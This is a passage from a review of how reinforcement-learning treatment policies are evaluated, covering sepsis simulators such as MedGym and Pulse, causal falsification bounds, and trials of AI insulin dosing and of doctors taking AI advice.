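EpiCare, which Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick released in 2024, simulates patients who move between states of an invented disease until they recover or treatment ends. Offline reinforcement learning could improve on the simulated standard of care with plenty of data, but not with the amounts typical of clinical studies. Several standard methods of off-policy evaluation also failed to estimate the policies' true values adequately. That failure is more worrying than a poor policy, because a researcher with only hospital records would not know that the policy was poor.

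In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built each simulator by fitting a network to one real sepsis patient's record in MIMIC-III. They guided the fitting with simple equations for how oxygen, lactate and other measurements affect one another. For the offline tests they used 110 of these simulators, grouped into ten clusters of similar patients. In each cluster, ten simulators supplied the training data and one served as a test patient.

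The table gives the average SOFA score of the ten test patients after 96 hours, where lower is better. The "guarded" method is a version of Q-learning that lowers the value of states and doses with little support in the data.

| Data used to train the policy | Deep Q-network | Guarded Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The test patient's own simulator | 7.81 | 5.82 |
| The ten training patients in the same cluster | 7.74 | 7.00 |
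| All 100 training patients | 9.34 | 7.06 |

The policy that generated the data scored 5.16, better than any policy the offline methods learned from those data. It was hard to beat because it had learned by trial and error on each patient's simulator. The guarded method's built-in caution helped at every level, though ten test patients are too few for small differences to mean much. The best offline result also depended on a simulator fitted to data from the test patient's entire stay, which no doctor has when treatment begins. Wang and colleagues treat that result as an upper limit on what personal models could achieve.

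The choice of score matters as much as the choice of algorithm. SOFA counts a high vasopressor dose as a sign of failing circulation, which is sensible when doctors give the drug only to patients who need it. But a policy can lower the score by withholding the drug. Blood pressure is not among the six measurements the simulator tracks, so the simulator cannot show it falling as a result. In the simulator's built-in equations, vasopressors also raise lactate. A policy of giving less vasopressor could therefore do well in this simulator and harm patients in shock.

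MedGym also includes patients with low blood pressure, but it builds their simulators from the synthetic Health Gym data, so a policy that does well in them has done well in a model of records that another model generated.

Such benchmarks can show that an algorithm fails even under favourable conditions, or that an evaluation method ranks policies wrongly, but not that real patients would respond as the simulated ones do. Wang and colleagues note that each patient's record contains the response to only one course of treatment, so checking the simulator against a second hospital's records would not show how patients would have responded to other courses.

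### Trying to prove a simulator wrong

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) explain why patient records alone cannot prove that a simulator is accurate. Even unlimited records would not show how patients would have fared under treatments they did not receive, unless researchers assume that the records include every confounder. Without that assumption, records can still sometimes prove that a simulator is wrong.

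The method considers the most extreme possibilities. In the example hospital, 181 of the 500 treated patients died. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have died with treatment, but the number must be between 0 and 500. If the hospital treated everyone, mortality would therefore be between 18.1 and 68.1 per cent. A simulator that predicts 10 per cent is wrong, regardless of what the doctors knew but did not record.

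A harmful model can still pass this check. The model that omits severity predicts 36.2 per cent mortality with treatment and 9.6 per cent without, so it wrongly recommends treating nobody. Yet both predictions lie within the limits, which for treating nobody run from 4.8 to 54.8 per cent.

The limits widen as courses of treatment get longer. As a share of the whole possible range, their width is

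$$1-P(\text{doctors gave this sequence of doses})$$

If 1 per cent of patients received a sequence of treatments, the limits that can be set on its average outcome from the records still span 99 per cent of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues narrowed these limits by also using what happened to patients partway through treatment, since a sequence that is rare overall may be common among patients whose condition develops in a certain way.

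They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator that uses equations of physiology, rather than patterns learned from records, to calculate how the body responds. They chose 1,442 hypotheses using data from 583 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Each hypothesis was that the simulator's average for one measurement, in one group of patients under one sequence of doses, was either not too low or not too high. They then tested the hypotheses on data from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,094 other patients.

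The researchers rejected 85 of the 1,442 hypotheses, or about 6 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because they set the threshold to keep the risk of even one false rejection at or below 5 per cent. With a less strict method, based on resampling, they rejected 281. Pulse's predictions tended to be too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose.

Most of these failures may have little to do with how Pulse responds to treatment. The version the researchers used accepts a patient's own starting values for heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, but starts chloride, sodium, temperature and most other measurements at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern measurements that start at a default, and the other two concern systolic blood pressure. The simulator would fail on a septic patient whose sodium was already abnormal on arrival, before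 any drug had an effect. The test shows that these outputs are wrong for such patients, but a developer would still have to find out why.

The strict test rejected none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate, which could mean that Pulse simulates heart rate well or that the limits were too wide to catch its mistakes. Applying the same test to a transition model learned from records could expose some of that model's errors, as comparing simulated patients with doctors' notes did for the AI Clinician, but passing it would not mean the model is safe for choosing doses.

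### Tests with doctors and patients

The whole approach has come closest to being tested in insulin dosing. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a system whose policy learned to adjust insulin by interacting with a model fitted to patient records. Its developers first compared its doses with those of junior and intermediate-level doctors, partly through a blinded review, and the system did better. In 2023 they reported a study of 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which staff could accept or reject each recommended dose.

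The patients' mean daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had a severe episode of low glucose. However, the study had no comparison group. Glucose would probably have fallen without the system, because patients in hospital eat regular meals and have frequent glucose tests, and their doctors would have adjusted the insulin anyway. Staff could reject the system's doses, which protected the patients but means that the result does not show what the policy would have done alone.

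In a 2025 randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues tested a decision-support system at several hospitals on patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. The system recommended doses of injected insulin for one group, and senior endocrinologists set them for the other. The trial measured the share of time over five days that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. This was 76.4 per cent with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials. The difference of 2.7 points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse than the specialists.

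This trial is much stronger evidence than any estimate from records, because it assigned patients to each kind of dosing at random. It supports the claim that software can match specialists at adjusting insulin for a few days in hospital. The review describes the system only as driven by machine learning, so the trial is not clear evidence for policies trained inside a patient model and should not count as a test of RL-DITR.

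Success with insulin would not transfer easily to sepsis. Glucose responds within hours, a quick blood test can measure the response, and the next dose can correct a mistake. A sepsis policy designed to improve 90-day survival gets only one result per patient, long after its last decision. Blood pressure gives faster feedback, but as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in their reply, treatments that improve such short-term measurements have sometimes worsened long-term survival in trials.

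For radiotherapy, the evidence so far concerns doctors' decisions. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, the developers of the dosing tool asked radiation oncologists to choose doses for past patients, first without the tool's advice and then with it. The doctors could ignore the advice, and they changed their decisions in about half the cases. The patients had already completed treatment, so the study could not measure the advice's effect on tumour control or lung damage.

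*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did something similar with critical-care doctors. The doctors chose from a grid of treatments for each case and could depart from the advice. The researchers scored each choice against experts' ratings and recorded whether the advice had mentioned that treatment, a neighbouring one on the grid, or neither. They also calculated how often doctors would have chosen the best-rated treatment if they had always followed the advice. This separates the quality of the advice from its effect on doctors, which are otherwise hard to tell apart in a trial where doctors can overrule the advice. But the study measured success by expert opinion, and if experts share the habits recorded in the hospital data, a policy can agree with them and still be no better for patients.

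Fan and colleagues, who searched the literature on medical world models up to July 2026, call for prospective studies at several hospitals that measure outcomes important to patients. They also say that stronger claims need stronger evidence, and that systems that help plan treatment need the strongest.
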